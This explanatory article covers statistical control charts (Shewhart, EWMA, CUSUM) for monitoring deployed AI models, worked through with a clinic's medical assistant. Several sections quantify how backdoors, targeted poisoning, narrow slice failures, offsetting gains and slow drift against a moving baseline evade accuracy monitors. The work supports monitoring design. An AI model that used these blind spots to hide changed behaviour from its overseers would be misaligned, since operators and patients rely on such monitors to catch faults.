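# When accuracy monitoring can and cannot detect targeted changes in a deployed model

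## Accuracy monitoring and control charts

Accuracy monitoring means checking how often a deployed machine-learning model's outputs are right and raising an alarm when that rate changes. Operators do it because a model that passed its tests before release may behave differently afterwards. Users may ask new kinds of questions, the developer may ship an update, a document collection the model uses may change, or someone may have tampered with its training data.

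Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart in 1924 for use in manufacturing. Over the following decades, statisticians worked out how quickly any control chart can detect a change at a given rate of false alarms. Monitoring practice for AI systems is less settled. In *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) quote practitioners who repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring methods.

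Operators often monitor only a model's average accuracy. Whether that average can reveal a change depends on how much of the model's behavior the change affects, how quickly the change happens, and how the alarm rule works.

### What an operator records

Suppose a group of clinics uses a medical assistant, a language model that answers patients' questions. The operator can log every question (the input) and answer (the output), but can't tell from these alone whether the answer was right. That judgment, called the label, comes from another source and usually arrives later. For example, a nurse reviews a sample of answers, or a diagnosis weeks later confirms or contradicts the advice. Where human labels are too slow or too expensive, the operator can have a second language model grade each answer. This grade is called a judge score.

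The operator then codes each graded answer as right or wrong and averages the results over a day or a week. The resulting accuracy, or its complement, the error rate, is an aggregate metric, meaning a single number for all monitored cases. The operator cannot tell from this number which questions the assistant got wrong.

Averaging over a long period also delays detection. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020) describe this delay in German hospitals in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*. Each hospital submits its data by the end of February of the following year, and the regulator compares the annual mean with a national target. Up to a year and a half can pass between a bad outcome and any intervention, and the annual mean hides trends and seasonal effects within the year. To address this, they studied updating the evidence after every patient, as the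 later charts in this section do.

### Narrow, triggered and gradual changes

Suppose the assistant stops recommending the shingles vaccine to patients who should have it, while its other advice stays the same. Questions about that vaccine are a slice, which is a defined part of the inputs, such as one topic, task or user group. A narrow change alters behavior on one slice and leaves behavior on the rest nearly unchanged.

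The assistant might instead omit the vaccine only when the question contains a particular phrase, and recommend it correctly otherwise. This is called a triggered change. A reviewer who reads a hundred vaccine questions without the phrase will find nothing wrong.

The fault could also be gradual, growing in small steps over many cases. The assistant might leave out the vaccine in one relevant answer in a hundred this month, two in a hundred next month, and so on up to all of them. "Narrow" describes which inputs a fault affects, "triggered" describes the condition under which it appears, and "gradual" describes its pace, so a single fault can be all three at once.

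Any of these can happen by accident. An update may damage one topic, or a clinic may delete the page on shingles from the documents that the assistant consults. They can also be deliberate. Targeted poisoning corrupts training data so that a model misbehaves on chosen inputs and behaves normally elsewhere. A backdoor is a planted behavior that a trigger switches on. Researchers who study such attacks usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted inputs on which the planted behavior appears, and clean accuracy, which is accuracy on ordinary inputs that are not the target and contain no trigger. Because most traffic is ordinary, the operator's aggregate metric lies close to clean accuracy, which can stay almost unchanged even when an attack succeeds on nearly every targeted input.

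### Shewhart charts and moving averages

A control chart tracks a statistic over time and raises an alarm when it leaves limits set from normal operation. In the standard form, which NIST's *What are Control Charts?* describes, a center line marks the mean during normal operation, and lines above and below it mark the limits. Shewhart's version puts the limits *k* standard deviations from the mean, usually with *k* = 3, and raises an alarm whenever a single point falls outside them.

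If the clinics grade 400 answers a day and the assistant is normally right on 90% of them, chance alone gives the daily accuracy a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The three-sigma limits are then 85.5% and 94.5%. If the daily figures follow a normal distribution, an unchanged model falls outside these limits on 0.27% of days, or about one false alarm every 370 days. NIST acknowledges that the three-sigma convention is arbitrary and that the right setting depends on how many needless investigations management will tolerate. The assumption of a normal distribution fails for counts of rare events. For a count that follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.8, the chance of exceeding the upper three-sigma limit is 0.009, about nine times the nominal rate, so an operator who charts rare, serious errors this way will get more false alarms than planned.

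The main weakness of the Shewhart chart is that it tests each point separately. If the assistant's accuracy drops permanently to 88%, the daily figure will still fall inside the limits on about 94 days in 100, and the first alarm will take around 16 days on average. Ten days in a row at 88% would look suspicious together, but the rule never combines them. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, calls this "information loss". It also notes that, for a given rate of false alarms, the Shewhart chart maximizes the chance of detecting a change at the moment it occurs.

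An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart keeps a memory. Its statistic is a blend of the newest observation $Y_i$ and the previous value of the statistic:

$$Z_i = \lambda Y_i + (1-\lambda) Z_{i-1}$$

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the chart is a Shewhart chart, and smaller values give past observations more influence. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculated how many observations such charts need, on average, to raise an alarm after the mean shifts. They set every chart to the same false alarm rate, one per 500 observations, so the figures are comparable.

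| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Shewhart | EWMA, λ = 0.25 | EWMA, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 374 | 170 | 84.1 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 48.2 | 28.8 |
| 1 | 54.6 | 11.1 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

Memory makes a chart much faster at detecting small shifts and slightly slower at detecting large ones. The chart with the longest memory in this table detects a shift of half a standard deviation seven times as fast as Shewhart's, but takes about one and a half observations longer to detect a shift of four standard deviations.

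### CUSUM

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up evidence of a shift case by case and alarms when the sum passes a threshold. E. S. Page published it in 1954. The evidence from one case is its log-likelihood ratio: the logarithm of how probable the observation would be after the change, divided by how probable it was before. The ratio is positive when the observation fits the changed model better and negative when it fits the normal model better. The chart updates its sum $S_t$ after every case:

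$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\right), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

Here $f_0$ gives the probabilities in normal operation and $f_1$ the probabilities after the change.

For right-or-wrong answers the operator has to name two error rates, the normal one and the smallest one that would be unacceptable. Say these are 10% and 20%. A wrong answer is then twice as probable after the change as before it, so it adds ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.69 to the sum. A right answer adds ln(0.80/0.90), which is −0.12. Hubig and colleagues use the same weights for surgical complications. Ten graded answers from the medical assistant might go like this, with a threshold of 2:

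| Answer | Grade | Log-likelihood ratio | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | −0.12 | 0 |
| 2 | right | −0.12 | 0 |
| 3 | right | −0.12 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | +0.69 | 0.69 |
| 5 | right | −0.12 | 0.58 |
| 6 | right | −0.12 | 0.46 |
| 7 | wrong | +0.69 | 1.15 |
| 8 | wrong | +0.69 | 1.84 |
| 9 | right | −0.12 | 1.73 |
| 10 | wrong | +0.69 | 2.42 (alarm) |

The first three rows show why the formula includes a zero. Without it, three right answers would take the running total down to −0.35, and later errors would have to make up that deficit before the total could rise above zero. The zero stops the total from going negative, so a long record of right answers cannot delay the alarm. About six right answers in a row still cancel a single error.

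A threshold of 2 is much too low for real use, because three wrong answers in a row are enough to exceed it, and an assistant with a steady 10% error rate will regularly produce such runs. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones, and the classical theory quantifies this tradeoff.

### How fast a chart can be

Two averages describe a chart's performance. The false-alarm interval, written γ, is the average number of cases between alarms when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the average number of cases between a real change and the alarm.

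Both are averages of quantities that vary widely. Lucas and Saccucci found that the waiting time to a false alarm nearly follows a geometric distribution, like the number of die rolls needed to get a six. With γ = 1,000, half of first false alarms come before about case 693, and roughly one in ten comes within the first hundred cases. Hubig and colleagues think this makes γ a poor guide for clinicians choosing a setting. They propose fixing the probability of a false alarm within a set number of patients instead. To find the threshold, they simulate many sequences from a hospital with normal performance, record the highest value the sum reaches in each, and set the threshold so that only the chosen share of sequences exceeds it.

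In the simulations, detection also depended heavily on the number of cases. For late surgery on hip fractures, a failure that affects about one patient in five, the chart caught 99.25% of simulated deteriorations at its most sensitive false-alarm setting and the largest deterioration tested. In small hospitals, with about seven relevant patients a year, the chart raised no alarm during the whole year for most simulated deteriorations.

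What sets the pace of detection is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written *D*: the average evidence per case that distinguishes behavior after a change from behavior before it. Formally it is the mean of the log-likelihood ratio when the observations come from the changed model:

$$D = \sum_x f_1(x)\,\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

For the assistant whose error rate goes from 10% to 20%, *D* = 0.20 × 0.693 − 0.80 × 0.118, which is about 0.044. After the change, the CUSUM rises by that amount per answer, on average. Before the change, its increments average about −0.037, so the sum keeps falling back to zero.

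Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, turned the exchange between false alarms and delay into an optimization problem. Among all alarm rules with a false-alarm interval of at least γ, find the one with the smallest worst-case delay. The worst case is severe, since it covers every possible moment of change and also every possible run of observations before it, including those that leave the chart least prepared. Lorden showed that Page's CUSUM solves the problem approximately, with the approximation improving as γ grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, removed the approximation and proved the rule exactly optimal. (The exact result, Xie and colleagues note, is for a version that applies the floor just before adding the new ratio. With any threshold above zero it alarms at the same moments.)

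The delay that goes with this optimum has a simple form when γ is large:

$$\text{detection delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

In the formula, ln γ is the threshold the sum must reach, and *D* is the rate at which it rises per case. No rule can achieve a shorter delay to first order, even under a milder definition that averages delay over the observations before the change.

With γ = 10,000 answers, the threshold is 9.2 and the assistant's jump from 10% to 20% errors takes about 207 answers to detect. The threshold grows with the logarithm of γ, so increasing the interval between false alarms to 100,000 answers adds only 52 answers to the delay. Small changes take much longer to detect because *D* falls roughly with the square of the shift. If the error rate rises only to 15%, *D* is 0.012 and the formula gives about 750 answers. A narrow change is therefore hard to detect in an aggregate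 metric, because it moves the overall error rate very little.

The formula is rough at the settings many operators use, and it overstates the delay when the shift is small and γ is short. In the EWMA table above, a shift of one standard deviation has *D* = 0.5, so the formula gives ln 500 / 0.5 = 12.4 observations, close to the 11 that the better charts took. For half a standard deviation it gives 50, but one of the charts took 28.8. Individual delays also vary widely around their average. Xie and colleagues illustrate CUSUM with a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation and a threshold of 2, and their example alarms after 60 observations, whereas a sum rising at its average rate would have taken 400 to reach the threshold.

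The theorem's assumptions are a more serious problem for an operator. It assumes that the observations are independent, the change is abrupt, and the operator knows both the old and the new distribution. Nobody knows the new distribution in advance, and a wrong guess can make detection much worse. *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024), a study led from the US Food and Drug Administration, provides numbers that illustrate this. It simulates a daily performance score that drops from 0.86 to 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and applies a form of CUSUM that adds up each day's deviation from the normal mean, minus a fixed allowance. The allowance reflects the guess about the size of the change, and for normally distributed data the best value is half the expected shift. The drop here is 0.6 standard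 deviations, so the matching allowance is 0.3 standard deviations.

The study tried allowances of 0.6 and 1.0. With an allowance of 0.6 and the lower of two thresholds, the chart took 26.5 days to alarm and raised a false alarm every 404 days. With an allowance of 1.0 and the same threshold, false alarms came 8,197 days apart, but detection took 184 days. The classical formula gives an achievable delay of about 50 days for that false-alarm interval. A chart tuned for large failures detects small ones slowly, even if it rarely raises false alarms. Here, the allowance of 1.0 exceeds the drop itself, so the sum tends downward even after the change, and only a run of unusually bad days can carry it over the threshold.

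The same method detected a larger shift quickly. Prathapan and colleagues ran a cancer-detection model on mammograms from 100 healthy patients a day, then applied a filter that removed noise from the images. The model's specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears, rose from 0.837 to 0.876. With a suitable setting, the chart raised an alarm after about four days on average, with an estimated 990 days between false alarms. The alarm was useful even though specificity had improved, because a model that clears more healthy patients may also be clearing more sick ones. The researchers tracked only specificity because the screening data contained too few cancers to track how often the model missed them.

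All of these charts also need data from a period of normal operation to estimate the mean and the spread. An operator can set the limits once from a reference period (a fixed baseline) or keep re-estimating them from recent data (a moving baseline). This choice matters most for gradual changes.

### Language models as a process over time

This theory fits factory measurements and mammogram scores fairly well, but conversations with a language model less well. The statistician Yao Xie (2026) addresses this mismatch in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, written in June 2026 for a discussion in *The American Statistician*. Xie argues that operators should treat a deployed language model as a process that unfolds over time, and ask whether its behavior has changed as well as whether a given answer is good.

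In Xie's notation, each interaction consists of a prompt $P_t$, a response $R_t$ and any feedback $U_t$ that follows from a user, a tool or the surroundings. These interactions are not independent. For example, a patient confused by an answer about side effects asks a follow-up question, and the assistant's next answer depends on the whole exchange. Users also learn what works and change how they ask. A false-alarm interval calculated for independent cases may therefore be wrong for real traffic, where errors can cluster. Xie suggests looking for a change in how each score depends on the history before it, a harder problem than the one Lorden posed.

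To apply a control chart to conversations, the operator computes a single score for each interaction from the prompt, the response, the feedback and the history, then runs a chart such as CUSUM on the sequence of scores. When the chart raises an alarm, the operator might recalibrate the system, fall back to another one, call in human reviewers or suspend a single feature. Xie adds that any calibration guarantee from before the alarm may have to be rebuilt, since it applied to the system before it changed.

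The article is a position piece and reports no experiments, so it gives no delays or false-alarm intervals for a real language model. Its most practical point concerns which score to chart, since accuracy is only one option. The score could also measure refusals, calibration (how well the model's confidence matches how often it is right), how often users correct the answer, or the error rate for one subgroup of users. Some of these are easier to obtain than accuracy. For example, an operator can count refusals from the outputs alone, without waiting for a nurse's verdict. Each score also has its own *D* for a given change. If the medical assistant stops recommending the shingles vaccine, *D* is small for the overall error rate and large for the error rate on questions about that vaccine, though both come from the same log.

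## How a narrow change shows up in the average

When a fault affects only one slice, an operator can use the size of the slice, the rise in its error rate and the assistant's normal error rate to calculate in advance how small *D* is for the overall error rate.

Most failures in a small part of the input space do change the average, but it takes many cases to notice the change. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of research on monitoring, describes such failures as invisible to global metrics, which is strictly true of only a few kinds.

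### The dilution formula

Suppose a slice makes up a share *s* of the monitored cases and its error rate rises by *d*, while error rates everywhere else stay the same. Then:

$$\text{rise in the average} = s \cdot d$$

Suppose a medical assistant is normally wrong on 5% of questions, whatever the topic, and its error rate on shingles questions jumps to 95% (*d* = 0.90). If shingles questions are 1% of traffic, the average error rate rises by 0.9 percentage points, to 5.9%. If they are 0.1% of traffic, it rises to 5.09%, and if they are 0.01%, it rises to 5.009%.

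Web companies face the same problem in A/B tests, which show two versions of a service to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* (Deng and Hu, 2015) reports that some search features at Microsoft affected less than 0.1% of traffic. Comparing all users then has little statistical power, so for any feature that affected less than 20% of traffic, Microsoft also required an analysis of the affected traffic alone. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) estimates that this reduces variance roughly twentyfold for a feature that reaches 5% of users. But the method requires knowing which feature changed. Operators watch the average mainly because they don't know where a fault will appear, so they can't narrow the analysis in this way.

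The formula is exact when every case counts equally. It can fail on the many dashboards that first compute a rate for each user or clinic and then average those rates. Deng and Hu give an example with two users and a feature that saves 100 milliseconds in one of the first user's two sessions and 20 milliseconds in one of the second user's ten. The average saving per session is 50 milliseconds for the first user and 2 for the second, so the overall effect is 26. Multiplying the average saving when the feature appears (60) by the average share of affected sessions (30%) gives only 18. An operator who averages over clinics should calculate *s·d* for each clinic and then average the results.

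### Evidence per case

A rise of 0.9 percentage points may look easy to spot, but single graded answers are very noisy. At a 5% error rate, the standard deviation of one right-or-wrong grade is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95}$, or 21.8 percentage points, so the rise is only 0.041 standard deviations. For small shifts, *D* is half the square of the shift in standard deviations. With *p* for the normal error rate, that gives:

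$$D \approx \frac{(s \cdot d)^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

The approximation gives 0.00085 for the 1% slice, and the exact definition gives 0.00081. The approximation is proportional to *s*², so a slice a tenth the size provides about a hundredth of the evidence per case. If the alarm threshold stayed the same, the delay would grow as 1/*s*².

For comparison, *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) looks for the point where a language model starts making things up in its answer. It uses 33 measurements per token (a word or part of a word) and estimates that *D* is about 3.5. With a false-alarm interval of 100 tokens, the shortest possible delay is 1.3 tokens. With a failing slice of 1%, the overall error rate provides about 1/4,000 as much evidence per observation.

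The same square law applies to tests before release. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) calculates how many questions it takes to show that a compressed model, stored in fewer bits so that it costs less to run, is about as accurate as the original. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, a margin of two percentage points takes 2,164 questions and a margin of one point takes 8,656. Both figures assume that the true difference is zero and that the two models disagree about as often as such pairs typically do. On the same assumptions, a margin of 0.09 points, the amount the 0.1% slice adds to the average, would take about 1.1 million questions, far more than the roughly 14,000 in MMLU.

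### Delays for small shifts

Suppose the operator sets γ at 1,000,000 labelled cases. For the 1% slice, the classical formula, ln γ / *D*, gives a delay of 17,000 cases. For the 0.01% slice it gives about 160 million, which can't be right, because this chart raises an alarm after a million cases on average even if nothing has changed. The formula assumes that *D* stays fixed while γ grows, but here *D* is so small that even a million cases contain very little evidence of the change.

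Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, analyze this situation. They let the behavior after the change approach the behavior before it as γ grows, and prove that a CUSUM with threshold *h* then satisfies:

$$\gamma \approx \frac{e^{h} - h - 1}{D(\text{before}\,\|\,\text{after})} \qquad\qquad \text{detection delay} \approx \frac{e^{-h} + h - 1}{D(\text{after}\,\|\,\text{before})}$$

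*D*(after‖before) is the *D* used so far. *D*(before‖after) is the average evidence per case against a change while the model is still normal. For small shifts, the two are nearly equal. Statisticians already used both expressions as approximations, which the paper credits to Khan. Ramtin and colleagues prove that the expressions become exact in the limit, provided that the overshoot (the amount by which the sum passes the threshold) shrinks to zero. It does for right-or-wrong grades, because each grade moves the sum by less as the shift shrinks.

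The terms in the formulas come from two effects on the sum as it goes from zero to the alarm at *h*. Evidence moves it by *D* per case, downward in normal operation and upward after a change. The floor raises it back to zero whenever right answers would make it negative. In normal operation, the floor adds *e^h* − 1 in total, on average. The sum ends at *h*, so the downward drift has to remove the other *e^h* − 1 − *h*, and the first formula gives the time this takes. After a change, the floor adds only 1 − *e*^(−*h*), and evidence supplies the rest of *h*.

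When *h* is large, the threshold is close to ln(γ*D*), which is lower than the classical ln γ. When *h* is small, both numerators are close to *h*²/2, and the delay is almost as long as the false-alarm interval. The sum then reaches the threshold mostly through random fluctuation, whether or not there is a fault.

The small-shift formulas also fit the EWMA table better than the classical formula does. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the best chart in the table took 28.8 observations. The small-shift formulas give 26, and the classical formula gives 50.

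For the assistant, with *p* = 5%, the slice's error rate rising to 95% and γ = 1,000,000, they give:

| Slice's share of traffic | Average error rate after the change | *D* per case | Threshold *h* | Delay (labelled cases) | Classical formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.00081 | 6.65 | 7,000 | 17,000 |
| 0.1% | 5.09% | 0.0000085 | 2.48 | 184,000 | 1.6 million |
| 0.01% | 5.009% | 0.000000085 | 0.39 | 770,000 | 160 million |

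The delay grows more slowly than 1/*s*² because the threshold falls along with *D*. Halving the slice from 1% to 0.5% triples the delay, to about 21,000 cases. At the bottom of the table, the delay almost stops growing because it cannot exceed γ.

No alarm rule that uses only the stream of right-or-wrong grades can improve on these figures, because Moustakides proved that no such rule has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM at the same γ. The delay is the same whether the change is deliberate tampering or an accident with the same effect, such as a deleted document page.

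### When an alarm carries little information

In the last row of the table, the faulty assistant sets off an alarm every 770,000 cases and a normal one every million. If the operator restarts the chart after each alarm, a complete failure on the slice produces only 1.3 times as many alarms as no failure. Someone who put the probability of a fault at 50% before an alarm should raise it to about 56% afterwards. The same reasoning gives about 84% for the 0.1% slice and more than 99% for the 1% slice.

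How long detection takes relative to γ, the time between false alarms, depends on the product γ*D*, which is roughly the evidence that a change supplies in that time. Ramtin and colleagues prove that if γ*D* grows without bound, the detection delay becomes a vanishing fraction of γ, so an alarm is evidence of a change. If γ*D* stays bounded, the delay is of the same order as γ, and as γ*D* goes to zero, the delay approaches γ.

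An earlier paper, *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025), supports this. It models the evidence as a continuous random motion with a small drift, which describes a long stream of cases well when each case adds very little evidence. In that model, the two small-shift formulas hold exactly for any threshold. When γ*D* is one half, the delay is about 56% of γ.

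Raising γ makes alarms more informative but lengthens the wait for them. For the 0.01% slice, raising γ to 100 million cases increases the delay from 770,000 cases to 18 million, although the delay falls from 77% of the false-alarm interval to 18%. Whatever the threshold, it takes nearly 12 million labelled cases to collect one unit of evidence about this fault.

### Labels, tuning and the normal error rate

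The delays in the table are for the best case, in which someone labels every case, the operator has tuned the chart to the exact shift, and the normal error rate is known and constant.

Suppose instead that the clinics receive 40,000 questions a day and nurses grade 400 of them, chosen at random, so the chart covers 1% of the traffic. The effect on the delay depends on whether the operator keeps the false-alarm interval at one million graded answers or one million questions asked.

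| Slice's share of traffic | Every question graded | 1% graded, γ = 1 million graded answers | 1% graded, one false alarm per million questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,000 | 700,000 | 185,000 |
| 0.1% | 184,000 | 18 million | 770,000 |
| 0.01% | 770,000 | 77 million | 970,000 |

(All delays are in questions asked.)

If only one answer in a hundred is graded and γ is a million graded answers, false alarms come almost seven years apart and every delay is a hundred times longer. A change in the 0.1% slice then takes about 460 days to detect. Allowing one false alarm per million questions, or one every 25 days, cuts that delay to 19 days, but makes an alarm weak evidence of a fault. Grading one answer in a hundred has almost the same effect as making the slice ten times smaller, because each divides the evidence per question by about a hundred.

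Tuning also matters, as Prathapan and colleagues showed in their simulation, and the operator doesn't know *s* or *d* in advance. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, describes a version of CUSUM that partly solves this problem by estimating the size of the shift from the data. To first order, its delay matches that of a chart tuned to the true shift. This guarantee applies to a fixed shift as γ grows, so it is of little use when γ*D* is small.

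The operator also has to know the normal error rate precisely. It takes about 59,000 graded answers to get the standard error down to the size of the rise caused by the 0.1% slice. For the 0.01% slice it takes 5.9 million, and the assistant would have to stay unchanged while it produced them.

### Changes that leave no signal

In the examples so far, *D* was small but positive, so more data would eventually help. Sometimes *D* is exactly zero, which means the distribution of grades is the same before and after the change. A chart then alarms only as often as it would have without the change, no matter how many cases the operator grades.

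**The trigger never occurs in the monitored data.** If nurses grade the assistant on the same 500 test questions every week and none contains the trigger, the targeted change cannot affect the grades.

Srivastava (2026) proves a more general limit in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. It applies when evaluators draw inputs at random and see only the outputs, and when the unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one unless a trigger is present. In the worst case, any estimate of live risk has an expected error of at least a quarter of the difference in live risk between the two models, multiplied by the probability that the sample contains no trigger. A larger sample therefore helps only if it makes the trigger likely to appear.

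If one graded input in 100,000 contains the trigger, an operator must grade about 300,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Even then, the average is of little use, because a single extra wrong answer would be added to about 15,000 ordinary ones.

**The metric does not score the changed behavior.** If the nurses check whether the medical facts are right, and the assistant begins steering patients toward one pharmacy chain, every answer still passes. A metric can also miss part of a change. If a judge model catches only half of the new errors, the measured *d* is half as large and *D* falls to about a quarter.

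A reported score can also change a lot when the model's behavior has not changed. To grade answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a program has to extract the final number from the model's written solution. In a small experiment with one model on this task, Singh changed the extraction rule, and the reported accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% with no change in the model's output. That increase is far larger than the 0.9 points that a failing 1% slice adds to the average error rate. An operator who changes the grading rule therefore has to re-estimate the normal error rate before relying on the chart again.

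**A gain elsewhere cancels the loss.** Suppose an update breaks the assistant's answers on the 0.1% slice and lowers the error rate on everything else from 5% to 4.91%. The average error rate stays at 5%. Developers usually update a model to get this kind of general improvement, so cancellation doesn't require an unlikely coincidence or any intent to hide the fault.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that compressing a model can change many of its answers but leave accuracy about the same, because similar numbers of answers go from right to wrong and from wrong to right. They called these changes flips. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compression in a small decision-making model, therefore treats accuracy as the weaker signal and counts flips directly. It notes that a model can change 3% of its answers and keep the same accuracy.

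Singh measured flips on a larger scale, using published results for 1,707 pairings of a compressed model and its original on a given test. The two accuracies were identical in 145 pairings, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. The most extreme case was on a test of 198 questions, where 17.17% of the answers went from right to wrong and the same share went from wrong to right. Exact ties are easier to get by chance on a test that short, and the compressed model was an early one made by hobbyists. Across the 145 pairings, the median share of questions that changed was 7.2%. These results show that an unchanged average doesn't prove unchanged behavior. They don't measure how often a gain hides harm concentrated on one topic, because compression tends to spread damage across topics.

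When gains and losses cancel out in the average, the log still records both. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing whether the joint distribution of inputs and correctness has changed. This test can detect a decline in one group of patients even when overall performance is stable. The proposal covers models that predict a diagnosis or a risk, and leaves language models for later work.

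### When the average is enough

Because *D* depends on the product *s·d*, a small decline across all topics can be as easy to detect as a total failure on one. If the assistant's error rate rises from 5% to 7% everywhere, the best chart with γ = 1,000,000 detects the change after about 1,900 labelled cases, or five days of the nurses' grading. If the failing slice is 10% of traffic, detection takes fewer than 240 cases. For faults of this size, monitoring the overall error rate works well, and the operator doesn't need to guess where the problem is.

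An average can also reveal a narrow fault if it counts a kind of error that is normally rare. Suppose the nurses record omitted vaccines separately, and the assistant normally omits a vaccine in 1 of every 10,000 answers. When the 0.1% slice fails, that rate rises about tenfold. Detection then takes fewer than 10,000 labelled cases, compared with 184,000 for the overall error rate, even though both metrics average over all traffic. A chart restricted to shingles questions would need only a handful of them.

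A model's average performance can also change because its users change. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, simulated this with a model that detects signs of cancer in mammograms. They gave it batches with the same mix of patients as its training data, then halfway through began adding or removing patients from one subgroup. The model's sensitivity, the share of positive cases it flags, shifted with the mix even though the model stayed the same. They report that a CUSUM chart on sensitivity quickly detected these shifts.

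This kind of alarm is useful because patients are getting worse results. But ordinary variation in traffic can also hide a narrow fault. Suppose the assistant gets 20% of drug-interaction questions wrong, and such questions grow from 5% to 6% of traffic during flu season. The average error rate rises by 0.16 percentage points, nearly twice the rise from a complete failure on the 0.1% slice. If the operator widens the chart's limits to avoid an alarm every winter, the smaller rise becomes even harder to detect.

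## Slow changes and the choice of baseline

The delays calculated so far apply to faults that appear at full size. Many faults grow gradually, as when the documents an assistant consults go out of date one page at a time. Whether a chart detects a growing fault depends largely on whether its baseline is fixed or moving.

### A steady rise against a fixed baseline

Suppose the operator has set a fixed baseline, and the error rate then starts to rise by a constant amount *b* with each graded answer, so that by the *i*-th answer it is *bi* above normal. As before, the evidence per case for a small shift is the squared shift divided by 2σ², where σ² = *p*(1 − *p*). The total over *t* answers is then:

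$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{(bi)^2}{2\sigma^2} \approx \frac{b^2 t^3}{6\sigma^2}$$

Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, proved that when the evidence per case varies after a change, the shortest achievable delay for large γ is the time the total takes to reach ln γ. For a steady rise, that gives:

$$\text{detection delay} \approx \left(\frac{6\sigma^2 \ln \gamma}{b^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

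The usual CUSUM update can't achieve this delay, because the evidence in each answer depends on when the rise began. Liang and colleagues instead use a chart that adds up the evidence for every possible starting point within a recent stretch of cases and keeps the largest total. This requires knowing how steep the rise is, but they also give a version that estimates the path of the change from the data and has the same delay to first order.

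Suppose an assistant is normally wrong on 5% of questions, so σ² is 0.0475, and its error rate rises by one percentage point per 100,000 graded answers. With γ = 1,000,000, the delay is about 73,000 graded answers, or six months if nurses grade 400 a day. By the same formula, an abrupt jump to the error rate reached by then would take a third as long to detect. As with small abrupt shifts, ln γ probably overstates the threshold the chart needs. But the delay grows with the cube root of the threshold, so even halving the threshold would shorten the delay by only a fifth.

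| Rise per 100,000 graded answers | Delay (graded answers) | Rise by the time of the alarm | Extra wrong answers among those graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 16,000 | 1.6 points | 125 |
| 1 point | 73,000 | 0.73 points | 270 |
| 0.1 points | 340,000 | 0.34 points | 580 |

A slower fault takes longer to detect and causes more errors in total before the alarm, but it is smaller when the alarm comes. A chart with a fixed baseline therefore does catch a lasting slow change that moves the metric, although it may catch it late. (For extremely slow changes, the delay approaches γ and an alarm means little, as it does for very small abrupt shifts.)

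Changes that are both narrow and gradual take the longest to detect. Suppose shingles questions are 1% of traffic, and each month the assistant omits the vaccine from one more in every hundred answers to them. The average error rate then rises by about 0.01 percentage points a month, and the formula gives a delay of 33 months. By then, the assistant would be omitting the vaccine from a third of its answers to shingles questions.

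### Why operators let the baseline move

Few deployments stay the same for 33 months. Patients ask about new drugs, a new clinic joins with older patients, and medical guidelines change, so an answer that was right last year may now be wrong. A chart with a fixed baseline raises an alarm if any of these changes shifts average accuracy for long enough.

For instance, if the flu-season increase in drug-interaction questions became permanent, the average error rate would stay 0.16 points higher. With γ = 1,000,000, a chart tuned to that shift would alarm after about 92,000 graded answers, or less than eight months, even though the model hadn't changed. If the operator restarted the chart with the old limits, it would alarm again about eight months later. The usual remedy is a moving baseline, which the operator keeps re-estimating from the most recent *w* cases.

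### What a moving baseline absorbs

After a lasting shift, faulty cases gradually replace normal ones in the window. After *w* cases, the window contains only faulty ones, so the chart compares the faulty model with itself. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that from then on the chance of an alarm equals the false-alarm rate. The proof assumes that observations are independent and that the shift changes their level but not their spread.

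The signal also weakens before that point. Halfway through the window, the baseline has moved half the distance, so only half the shift is left to detect. The evidence over the whole window totals about *wD*/3, which is the most a lasting shift can provide.

Suppose the clinics re-estimate their baseline from the last 12,000 graded answers, a month's worth. If the assistant fails completely on a slice that is 1% of traffic, *D* is 0.00081, and the total evidence averages about 3.2, less than half the threshold of 6.65 for one false alarm per million cases. Chance variation may still trigger an alarm during that month, but after that the fault no longer makes an alarm more likely.

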